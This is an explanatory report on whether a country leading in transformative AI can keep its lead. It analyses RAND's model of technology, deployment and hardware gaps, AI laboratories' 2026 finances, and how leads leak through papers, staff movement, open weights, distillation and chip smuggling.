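# First-mover advantage in transformative AI, and whether a late entrant can catch up through state spending

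## What being first, staying ahead and catching up mean

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from arriving first, whether or not it lasts. Business scholars developed the idea to explain why the company that opens a market sometimes goes on to dominate it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to countries. On this view, whoever first builds the most important AI capabilities gains a lead in wealth and military power that nobody else can close. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that this belief is itself dangerous, because governments that expect an overwhelming and lasting advantage have reason to race for it as fast as they can.

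A government that starts late needs to know whether it can still catch up by spending public money. It can pay for chips, data centres, power stations and researchers, and it can run at a loss for years. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China, which have nearly all the leading laboratories, but the question matters at least as much to Europe and other states that have money but few laboratories of their own.

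### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The usual definition comes from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 described AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer this term to "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because it is defined by AI's effect on society. They find the other two terms poorly defined and not necessarily a guide to what matters. Most of the strategic literature still uses "AGI", which Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Such a system would very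 probably be transformative, but AI could transform an economy well before it reached that point.

The frontier is the capability level of the best existing models. Laboratories often keep stronger models in-house than they release, so the public frontier is somewhat behind the real one. The leader is the country or bloc with the most capable systems at a given time, and a late entrant is one that is behind and trying to catch up.

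Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation this hardware performs. It is the easiest input for a government to count and to withhold. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China down with export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries.

Knowledge and capability also spread from the leader to everyone else, which economists call diffusion. Any technology can spread through publications, trade, job changes and theft, and AI can also spread through open-weight releases and distillation. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the parameters produced by training, so anyone can download and run the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which copies part of that model's ability without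 requiring its parameters.

### First at what?

A country can be first to build a capability, first to put it to wide use, or first to own the inputs that everybody needs. In 2026, different countries hold these leads. American laboratories build the strongest models, but the United States ranks 21st in the world in adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The United Arab Emirates ranks first. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of its working-age population used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). By September the Emirates had pulled further ahead of second-placed Singapore, Jassem (2026) reported in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no laboratory at the frontier, but their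 companies supply essential inputs. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines for printing their finest patterns.

The adoption figures count everyone who uses AI products, whether for a weekly recipe or for most of a day's work. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines deployment more strictly, as how far a country has turned AI capability into productive labour across its economy. A country with fewer users but more thoroughly automated companies could be ahead on that measure. Sytsma's model separates the quality of the technology, its deployment and the supply of hardware because a lead in one can contribute to a lead in another.

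A late entrant's needs depend on its goals. A government that wants better hospitals and more productive factories may do well enough by renting foreign models early and using them widely. One that fears a foreign power could cut off the models, or turn them against it, has to worry about who builds them and who makes the chips.

### The case for arriving early and the case for arriving late

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces the benefits of being first to three sources: technological leadership, control of scarce resources, and the costs buyers face when they switch to a later brand. According to *Entry Timing Advantages*, a survey of the field, this became the most widely accepted classification. It was written about companies, so each source needs some adapting here.

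Technological leadership comes from experience and from winning research races. In AI it would consist of better models, unpublished training methods, and whatever a developer learns from running its systems for millions of customers. To stay ahead, the pioneer has to keep this knowledge to itself. Lieberman, in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), adds that such a lead is hard to hold where technology moves fast, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog. AI moves fast, but unlike diapers and operating systems, it may help to build its own successor. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised run of accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips. Fast progress of that sort would favour the leader.

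*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists hardware, data and research talent as the scarce resources in AI. Electricity is now scarce too. Lieberman doubts that buying up resources early gives companies much of an advantage in practice. Countries may be different, because a company can outbid its rivals for chips, but only a government can make it illegal to sell chips to them.

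Switching costs arise when customers have built their habits and systems around one supplier. A bank that has connected an AI model to its records, tested it for compliance and trained its staff on it will be slow to switch, and a foreign ministry may be slower still. Lieberman's later entry adds network effects, which arise when people prefer a product that others already use. It is unclear how strong these effects are in AI. A model that takes instructions in ordinary English is probably easier to replace than a conventional software package, and many companies already use several models at once.

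Entering late also has benefits, and Lieberman and Montgomery list four. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, they enter when much of the uncertainty has gone, new technology can give them an opening, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. A country that trails in AI can spend less on imitation than the leader spent on invention, because its researchers can read the leader's papers, download open-weight models and distil closed ones. Once somebody has shown that a capability is possible, and roughly which method produced it, others don't have to spend money on the dead ends. A late entrant can also start with newer equipment. A data centre that opens two years later can hold chips that do more calculation for the same money and electricity, while the leader is still paying off older ones.

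Historians have long noticed that a late start can help a country. In 1937 the Dutch historian Jan Romein argued that London still had gas lamps when other European capitals had electric light because its streets were already lit, so nobody was in a hurry to replace the lamps. In 1952 the economist Alexander Gerschenkron gave the idea its best-known form, the "advantage of backwardness". A country that industrialises late can adopt technology that others paid to develop. It has this advantage only if somebody is willing to sell it the new equipment, and export controls are meant to prevent such sales.

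Statistical studies of pioneer companies have not settled whether pioneers or later entrants generally do better. Lieberman himself now says only that being first is better in some circumstances (*How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, UCLA Anderson Review). Countries also differ from companies, because a beaten company leaves the market, while a beaten country still collects taxes and can try again.

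### Temporary leads and decisive ones

Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finishing line, and that developers may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. In such a race, being first means holding a lead that has to be continually defended. Most leads last only until rivals catch up, and one of those rivals may then move ahead.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a far stronger kind of advantage. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 AI Impacts essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that such a lead could emerge even from gradual progress. It also sets out why many people doubt that this could happen. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare,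 that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that its innovations will spread through trade and theft. If the project still gets ahead, they say, the others can form a coalition against it.

Sytsma's term, decisive economic advantage, describes a different route to a lasting lead. An initial lead reinforces itself through the economy, widening gaps in productivity and income until, barring a large outside shock, the follower can't feasibly restore the balance within a relevant period. The same initial margin could shrink or compound, depending on the economic feedbacks around the leader. Sytsma reserves "first-mover advantage" for the initial, time-limited lead, a narrower use than in the business literature. He also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from any intention to do so.

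Bostrom's concept concerns the leader's power over everybody else, while Sytsma's concerns what a follower could no longer do for itself. One could exist without the other. For example, a country might fall too far behind in income to catch up but still have nuclear weapons that deter others from attacking it.

### How far behind is behind?

The distance between a leader and a late entrant can be stated as a time lag or a capability gap, and confusing the two causes many problems. The time lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the late entrant has today. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are now, as a ratio or a difference on a stated scale.

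Suppose the late entrant follows the leader's path exactly, *L* months behind, and the leader's capability doubles every *d* months. The leader's systems are then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is about 1.4. If capability doubles every three months, the same lag gives a ratio of 4, and if it doubles every month, a ratio of 64. The late entrant can therefore fall further behind in capability even when its lag in months stays the same. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that the gaps between companies would probably grow if AI development became extremely rapid. If progress instead slows to one doubling every two years, the lag can grow to a year while the ratio stays at 1.4.

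Measuring a lead in time is practical because everyone agrees on the unit. Capability has no natural unit, and comparing the same two models by the ratio of their test scores, the length of tasks they can finish, or the compute behind them will give different answers. But the capability gap, measured on whatever scale is relevant to the contest, decides who wins a market or a battle.

Catching up can also mean several things. Strictly, it means closing the gap completely. Many governments would settle for staying close enough that nobody can coerce them, or for reaching a fixed level of capability, such as models good enough to defend their own networks, even if the frontier has moved further ahead. A country can catch up in models without catching up in anything else. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released R1, a model that appeared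 to match the American frontier through efficiency, at a fraction of the cost. An online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* discusses this case and warns that convergence in frontier capability is not the same as convergence in economic outcomes.

Late entrants also differ in what they lack. China is a close rival with strong laboratories, and its most obvious shortage is of advanced chips. The European Union has capital, universities and ASML but few leading laboratories, and it would have to create or attract much of the rest. A smaller state such as the Emirates or Singapore may have plenty of money per head, but its home market and pool of engineers are small. Dependable access to other people's models may be a more sensible aim for such a state than competing at the frontier.

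### The argument in four premises

The claim that late entrants cannot spend their way back into contention rests on four premises:

1. Some country reaches a key capability first, by a real margin.
2. Its lead grows faster than it leaks to others.
3. It can use the lead before losing it.
4. A late entrant's money cannot buy the missing inputs in time.

What counts as a real margin depends on how quickly the leader can exploit it. A few weeks would mean little if companies and armies take several years to put a new model to work, but might mean a great deal during a software intelligence explosion. Growth and leakage happen at the same time, so whether the lead widens or shrinks depends on which is faster. Examples of breakthroughs or stolen models are not enough to establish which way the lead is moving.

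Much of the writing about an AI race gives too little attention to how a state would use the technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. The successful state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do that, it would need systems that do specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and CNAS expects that converting AGI into these gains will sometimes prove unworkable.

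Together, the premises about margin, growth and use support the conclusion that a lead would last if rivals merely carried on as before. To show that a determined government could not undo the lead, the argument also needs the premise about money, which turns on whether spending can take effect in time. Money can quickly cover salaries and rented computing, but chip factories and power lines take longer to build, and money hardly helps with goods that a foreign government forbids anyone to sell. The faster the gap widens, the sooner the spending must take effect. Spending that comes too late to build a frontier laboratory in a country that has none may still be in time for a rival that lacks only chips.

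## How an early lead could feed itself

Three feedback loops could widen a developer's lead faster than rivals can narrow it by copying. Better models may speed up the research that produces the next models. Developers may learn from wide use how to improve their models, and the income from AI may pay for more hardware. In his study for RAND, Sytsma works out how strong these loops would have to be for the lead to grow despite imitation.

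### Research, deployment and income

The research loop starts when a laboratory has a model that can write code and run experiments. The laboratory sets many copies to work on its own problems, such as finding a more efficient way to train models. If they succeed, the next model arrives sooner than the human staff could have delivered it and is better at research. The laboratory then uses that model for the next round of research. A rival with weaker models gets less research help from them, so the leader may pull away even if both spend the same amount.

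Two things limit this feedback. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and experiments take chips and time however clever the researcher is. A software intelligence explosion would need the gains in research ability to outweigh both limits. Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, is counting on at least some of these gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core business plan in the company's share prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

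In the deployment loop, a developer learns from customers who use its model for real work. Their complaints, corrections and abandoned tasks show where the model fails, and the developer trains the next version on this data. The new version does more jobs reliably, so more customers use it for more things and generate more data. Some use teaches the developer less than others. A bank, for example, may refuse to let its supplier train on its records. The data also goes to whichever company runs the model. When people in the Emirates use an American chatbot, the American company learns from them, so high adoption in a country doesn't by itself start the loop there.

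In the income loop, a developer sells access to its models and spends the money on chips and data centres. With more hardware it can serve more customers and train larger models, which bring in more money. The same can happen to a whole country if AI makes its companies more productive and part of the extra income goes into hardware, even when the laboratories lose money. A chip shortage, which would normally hold a leader back, can protect it here because a poorer follower can't buy as many chips. Sytsma points out that this could continue even if the technology spread fairly freely. The follower would know how to build the model but couldn't run it on the same scale. He adds that China, which has shown that it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale, could gain an advantage this way without having the best models.

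### RAND's model of two rival blocs

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which each produce a single good from capital, human work and AI. He tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more the leader gets out of each unit of labour, human or artificial. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much further AI has enlarged the leader's effective workforce. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

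Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λ_x·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λ_z·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λ_h·Δh

The technology, deployment and hardware gaps each have a head-start term (φ, ξ or ψ), which is a temporary advantage for the leader that arises for reasons outside the model. Each also has a λ term, which is the effect of the gap on its own growth. If λ is negative, the gap fades. A technology gap fades as knowledge spreads, a deployment gap fades as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too, and a hardware gap fades as the follower builds. At λ_x = −0.14, for example, a technology gap left to itself halves in about five years. A positive λ_x represents the research loop, in which the leader pulls away faster as its technology improves.

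The remaining terms connect the gaps. Deployment improves technology at the rate β, but only if the AI is running, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. Better technology leads to wider deployment at the rate ρ. If the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware allows, τ reduces deployment. Finally, μ converts the income gap, Δy, into hardware.

The income gap depends on how quickly investment follows productivity. When capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both blocs, Δy equals Δx + Δz. When it adjusts slowly, only 70% of that sum appears in income at once, because Sytsma sets capital's share of output at 30%. The rest follows as the leader invests. If technology and deployment together make the leader's workforce twice as productive as the follower's, its income per head is at first about 1.6 times the follower's and later twice. Slow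 investment delays the full income gap but, as long as hardware is plentiful, doesn't affect whether the underlying gaps widen.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_x | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge at the bottom, a software intelligence explosion at the top |
| λ_z | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones and other technologies |
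| λ_h | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No empirical precedent |
| ρ | Extra deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 | No empirical precedent |
| μ | Extra hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| τ | Drag when deployment outruns hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to be wide |

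### When the gaps widen by themselves

When the head starts are over and hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if λ_x + λ_z is below zero and λ_x·λ_z is greater than β·ρ. A positive λ_x rules this out, because λ_z is always negative in Sytsma's ranges, which makes the product negative. In this model, even weakly self-accelerating research eventually widens the gap.

If both λs are negative, so that each gap would fade on its own, the gaps can still widen. This happens when

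β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z.

Sytsma uses the term "development or deployment flywheel" for a loop in which deployment improves the technology and better technology leads to more deployment. A leader can pull away if the strength of one full turn of this loop exceeds the combined speed at which its leads in technology and deployment fade. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, and even while the leader's technology is leaking.

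In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, which he calls a scaling wall, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the feedbacks is 0.005, far below the product of the fading rates, 0.0625. When the two fading rates are equal, the long-run growth rate of the gaps is λ + √(β·ρ). Here λ is −0.25, so the growth rate is about −0.18. The log gap therefore halves about every four years, and a leader whose technology was 50% better would be about 22% ahead after four years and about 11% ahead after eight.

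In the flywheel case, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The growth rate is −0.2 + 0.9, or 0.7 a year, so the log gap doubles about once a year, which squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader with 10% more income would be 21% ahead after a year, 46% after two and more than 100% after three. It would have a hundred times the follower's income after about five and a half years.

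That calculation leaves out a hardware shortage, and at these settings the leader would soon run into one. Its deployment would outgrow its chips, and from then on it could learn only as fast as it could build. The condition for divergence becomes

β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ).

This is the income loop, which Sytsma calls the hardware-reinvestment moat. Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), which runs more AI, which improves the technology (β). The condition compares this loop with the fading of the technology and hardware gaps, where reinvestment partly offsets the fading of the hardware gap. The flywheel case also meets this condition, since with his values of 0.1 for μ and −0.2 for λ_h the comparison is 0.09 against 0.02. But the log gap now doubles about every four and a half years, so growing from a 10% lead to a hundredfold one would take around 25 years, compared with five and a half when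 chips were plentiful.

The hardware condition is much harder to meet at ordinary levels of investment. Sytsma matches the bottom of his range for μ, 0.003, to worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the top, 0.1, to a mobilisation on the scale of a major war. At the bottom figure, with hardware leads fading at 0.2 a year and the strongest learning he allows, the gaps would widen only if a technology lead took more than 45 years to halve. With learning in the middle of his range and a technology lead that halves in five years, μ would have to be about 0.044, equivalent to investing more than 4% of GDP in AI infrastructure. A leader could conceivably spend that much, but only with a very rich AI sector or a government that treated AI as a national emergency.

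### A hundredfold gap in half the simulations

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow capital. About 20% of the runs converged, with little difference between the settings. The share that reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62% with a 24-month head start and fast capital.

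To open a hundredfold gap from parity in two decades, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. At the top of Sytsma's investment range, the leader would then spend ten times the follower's annual output on hardware every year. In the other divergent runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, a gap comparable to many that already exist between rich countries.

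Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ_x, meaning that research was self-accelerating. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment, and two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel condition is easy to meet within Sytsma's ranges. About two-thirds of random pairs of β and ρ meet it even when both gaps fade as fast as he allows. But the flywheel alone rarely produces a hundredfold gap, because deployment hits the hardware limit first and the income loop must then widen the gap further. The median run took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap with self-accelerating research and about 14.5 years without it, Sytsma writes. A few of the fastest runs took only three years.

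### Why these shares are not forecasts

These results depend heavily on how often Sytsma assumes that research accelerates itself. He draws λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws are positive, and all of those diverge by construction. The results therefore don't establish that a leader in AI has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

The overall share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap mostly reflects the odds assigned to a positive λ_x at the start. About 2,500 runs should have drawn a positive value, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached the gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is between 5% and 6%, and more than half converged. Someone who gave self-accelerating research (a positive λ_x) a one-in-ten chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

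The top of the range for λ_x also has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that progress in AI software is worth a doubling of compute every six months, or 1.4 log points a year. He supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. Studies of where AI progress comes from give some support for the half, but the quarter is an assumption, and the result depends largely on it.

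Another problem is that the calculation gives a fixed amount to add to the log gap each year, while λ_x multiplies the gap, so its effect compounds. The two agree only when the log gap is 1, which puts the leader about 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that point, the equation makes the lead grow faster than the estimate justifies.

The learning feedbacks are even less certain. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and he gives both a range from 0 to 1 to avoid excluding important possibilities. That is a reasonable way to explore a model, but spreading values evenly over a wide range is still an assumption about what is likely. A β of 0.5, the middle of the range, means that a leader with 2.7 times the follower's deployment gains another 65% in relative technology quality every year from learning alone. Large-scale use of AI agents may be that instructive, but no one has measured it,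 and if the true figure were 0.05, the flywheel would usually stall.

The head starts are also generous. On average draws, a two-year head start gives the leader log gaps of about 1 in both technology and deployment, before any fading or feedback. With fast capital, that is already a sevenfold difference in income. It would be extraordinary for one large economy to pull that far ahead of another in two years, and the size of the gap helps explain why the longest head starts produce the most extreme results.

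The shares Sytsma reports barely changed when he varied capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the hundredfold threshold. He also shifted the parameters of each illustrative case by 20% and almost always got the same kind of outcome. These checks are useful, but the shares depend mostly on the ranges for λ_x, β and ρ, which none of the checks narrows. The conditions for divergence are much more reliable than the percentages because they follow from the equations whatever the parameter values.

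### Human labour and fixed rates

RAND's appendices address the main assumptions behind the equations. The strongest is that AI can perfectly replace human labour in every task. If that were true, the economy would never run short of workers, so extra AI would always add to output. In a real economy, a hospital with excellent diagnostic software may still have to wait for nurses, and a drug company with many promising molecules still has to run trials.

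In his reply, Sytsma rewrites the model with AI and humans as imperfect substitutes. He finds that decisive advantage remains possible, though its timing and form would probably change, and says that imperfect substitution does not, as a general rule, make it more or less likely. Suppose AI does a tenth as much work as humans. If it is a perfect substitute, 1% more AI raises the effective workforce by 0.09%. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 2, the increase is 0.24%. Once AI does ten times as much work as humans, the increase is larger with perfect substitution (0.91%) than with an elasticity of 2 (0.76%). Less perfect substitution can therefore strengthen the effect of a deployment gap early on and weaken it later.

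This answers only part of the objection. Sytsma's appendix covers elasticities above 1, where enough AI can replace human work entirely. With an elasticity below 1, human work becomes a bottleneck. Each additional unit of AI adds less than the last, and the effective workforce approaches a ceiling no matter how many chips the leader installs. The deployment gap could then keep widening with hardly any effect on income. It is an open question whether the real economy's elasticity would be above or below 1, and the answer may differ between fields such as software and surgery.

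Sytsma also keeps every rate fixed for 20 years. He defends this as a first approximation but admits that learning from deployment might grow stronger as AI improves, and that imitation might speed up when a gap is large because there is more to copy. If catching up gets easier the further behind a country is, he notes, fewer combinations of parameter values would produce divergence, and a gap that would have widened forever would instead be very large but finite. Fixed rates make the hundredfold gaps look more inevitable than they would be if followers and their governments reacted.

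The model also leaves out allies, third countries and trade in AI services. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might benefit from buying the leader's AI products, and might then have less reason to develop its own. Such trade could widen or narrow the gap, because cheap access to good foreign models would raise the follower's income now, but the leader would gain the lessons from deployment.

### Do AI companies earn enough to pay for their hardware?

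Company accounts are one of the few direct ways to check whether the income loop already sustains itself. If it does, AI revenue should cover the cost of the computing that produces it and leave money for expansion. The two largest independent American laboratories had very different results in the third quarter of 2026.

| | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
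|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn | +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in three months, but the company still lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in. That adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, so these figures don't show how quickly OpenAI is using up its funds. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so the extra revenue didn't yet cover the extra spending, even though the loss per dollar of revenue shrank.

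Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs from revenue. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports a small unadjusted operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The adjusted result excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Computing and infrastructure cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). In 2025 they cost 160% of revenue, according to 虎嗅网's analysis of the prospectus, *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). Within a year, Anthropic's revenue went from falling far short of its computing costs to comfortably exceeding them, which is what the income loop would look like in its early stages.

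The two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger and means the two companies' margins are calculated on different bases. But the accounting difference can't explain a loss larger than OpenAI's entire revenue.

Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter because it had to rent a lot of computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts, as Nolan explains. When chips are scarce, the companies that own them charge more, so income from AI buys less new capacity. Competition also reduces that income. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts of its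 own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Sytsma's model leaves out these struggles over who keeps the income because he assumes competitive markets throughout.

Paying for this quarter's computing is also much easier than paying for the planned expansion. By mid-November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026), or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can honour those contracts only if its sales keep growing very fast or investors keep putting in money.

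So far investors have been eager. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had already raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's revenue from customers roughly covered its running costs, while investors paid for its expansion. At OpenAI, investors were covering the running costs as well.

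These financial accounts are evidence only about the company version of the loop. In Sytsma's equation, μ depends on the income gap between two whole economies, and a loss at OpenAI may be a profit for a chip designer or a saving for an American law firm. Testing the national loop would require evidence that AI was making the leader's economy grow faster than the follower's, and that the extra income was going into hardware.

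Much of the hardware race is funded by investors who expect future income. They advance the money because they believe in the leader's advantage, which lets the leader build before it has earned enough to pay for the hardware. This speeds up the feedback loop but also makes it vulnerable if investors lose confidence. Because this funding doesn't depend on profits that only a leader could have, a government can similarly fund a late entrant through years of losses, although very few governments could match what Anthropic alone has promised to spend.

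## How a lead leaks to rivals

Sytsma's model treats leakage as a single rate at which a technology gap shrinks. In practice, technology leaks to rivals in several ways, and each gives them only part of what they need. A research paper may explain a method without providing the data, while a smuggled chip provides computing power but not the knowledge to use it. How long a lead lasts depends on which parts leak and how quickly a follower can supply the rest.

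### What each route carries

Rivals can learn how a method works from published research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But papers usually leave out the training data and the many small fixes that made the method work. The leader can also learn from the follower's papers, and the efficient techniques that DeepSeek has published are just as useful to labs in San Francisco.

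Staff take the small fixes with them when they change jobs. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, and that confidentiality agreements don't stop people from taking general know-how to a new employer. But people move in both directions. Schneider and Mittelsteadt point out in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, started in AI at a Chinese company's laboratory in California. American laboratories can also outbid most rivals. Epoch AI puts early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power.

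Rivals can learn that something works without obtaining documents or hiring staff. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Several other laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. They knew the idea was worth pursuing, but they still had to work out a training method and pay for the training.

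An open-weight release gives other developers a finished model that they can adapt to new purposes. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But developers can't learn how to train a better successor from the parameters alone, and they get new models this way only as long as somebody chooses to release them.

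Distillation copies only the skills that are visible in a model's answers. The developer doing the copying discards the poor answers and can reuse the good ones indefinitely. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, added translations, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

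Small models learn less from distillation. When DeepSeek's R1 was the teacher, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. The student has to make those attempts itself, which takes a lot of compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer whose own company distils, describes copied answers as mostly a starting point and attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning.

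A stolen model is worth about as much to the thief as an open-weight one. Stolen methods may stay useful for longer, because they can help with the next model too. Abiri cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model and a breach at OpenAI that year that exposed details of its internal development work. Around that time, Amodei said a state that made stealing Anthropic's models its top priority would succeed.

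Smuggled or rented chips transfer no knowledge, but they give a rival the computing power that the other routes do not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. As of May 2026, American export rules covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. The House of Representatives had voted to close this gap, but the Senate had not. If it did, developers could lose access to the compute they rent.

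### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls each year because chips do more calculation per dollar, and because better algorithms and training data reduce the amount of calculation needed.

The hardware trend is fairly well measured. Hardware performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year (80% interval twofold to fiftyfold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* focuses on the cheapest models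 to reach each capability level.

These estimates differ so much partly because developers often keep their training compute secret and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular tests, which makes a low-cost imitation look more capable than it is.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of *s* each year, and chips provide 49% more compute per dollar each year, the same capability will cost $100 million/(1.49*s*)^*t* after *t* years.

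| Yearly software gain (*s*) | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | $67m | $45m |
| 2 | $34m | $11m |
| 3 | $22m | $5m |
| 10 | $6.7m | $450,000 |
| 50 | $1.3m | $18,000 |

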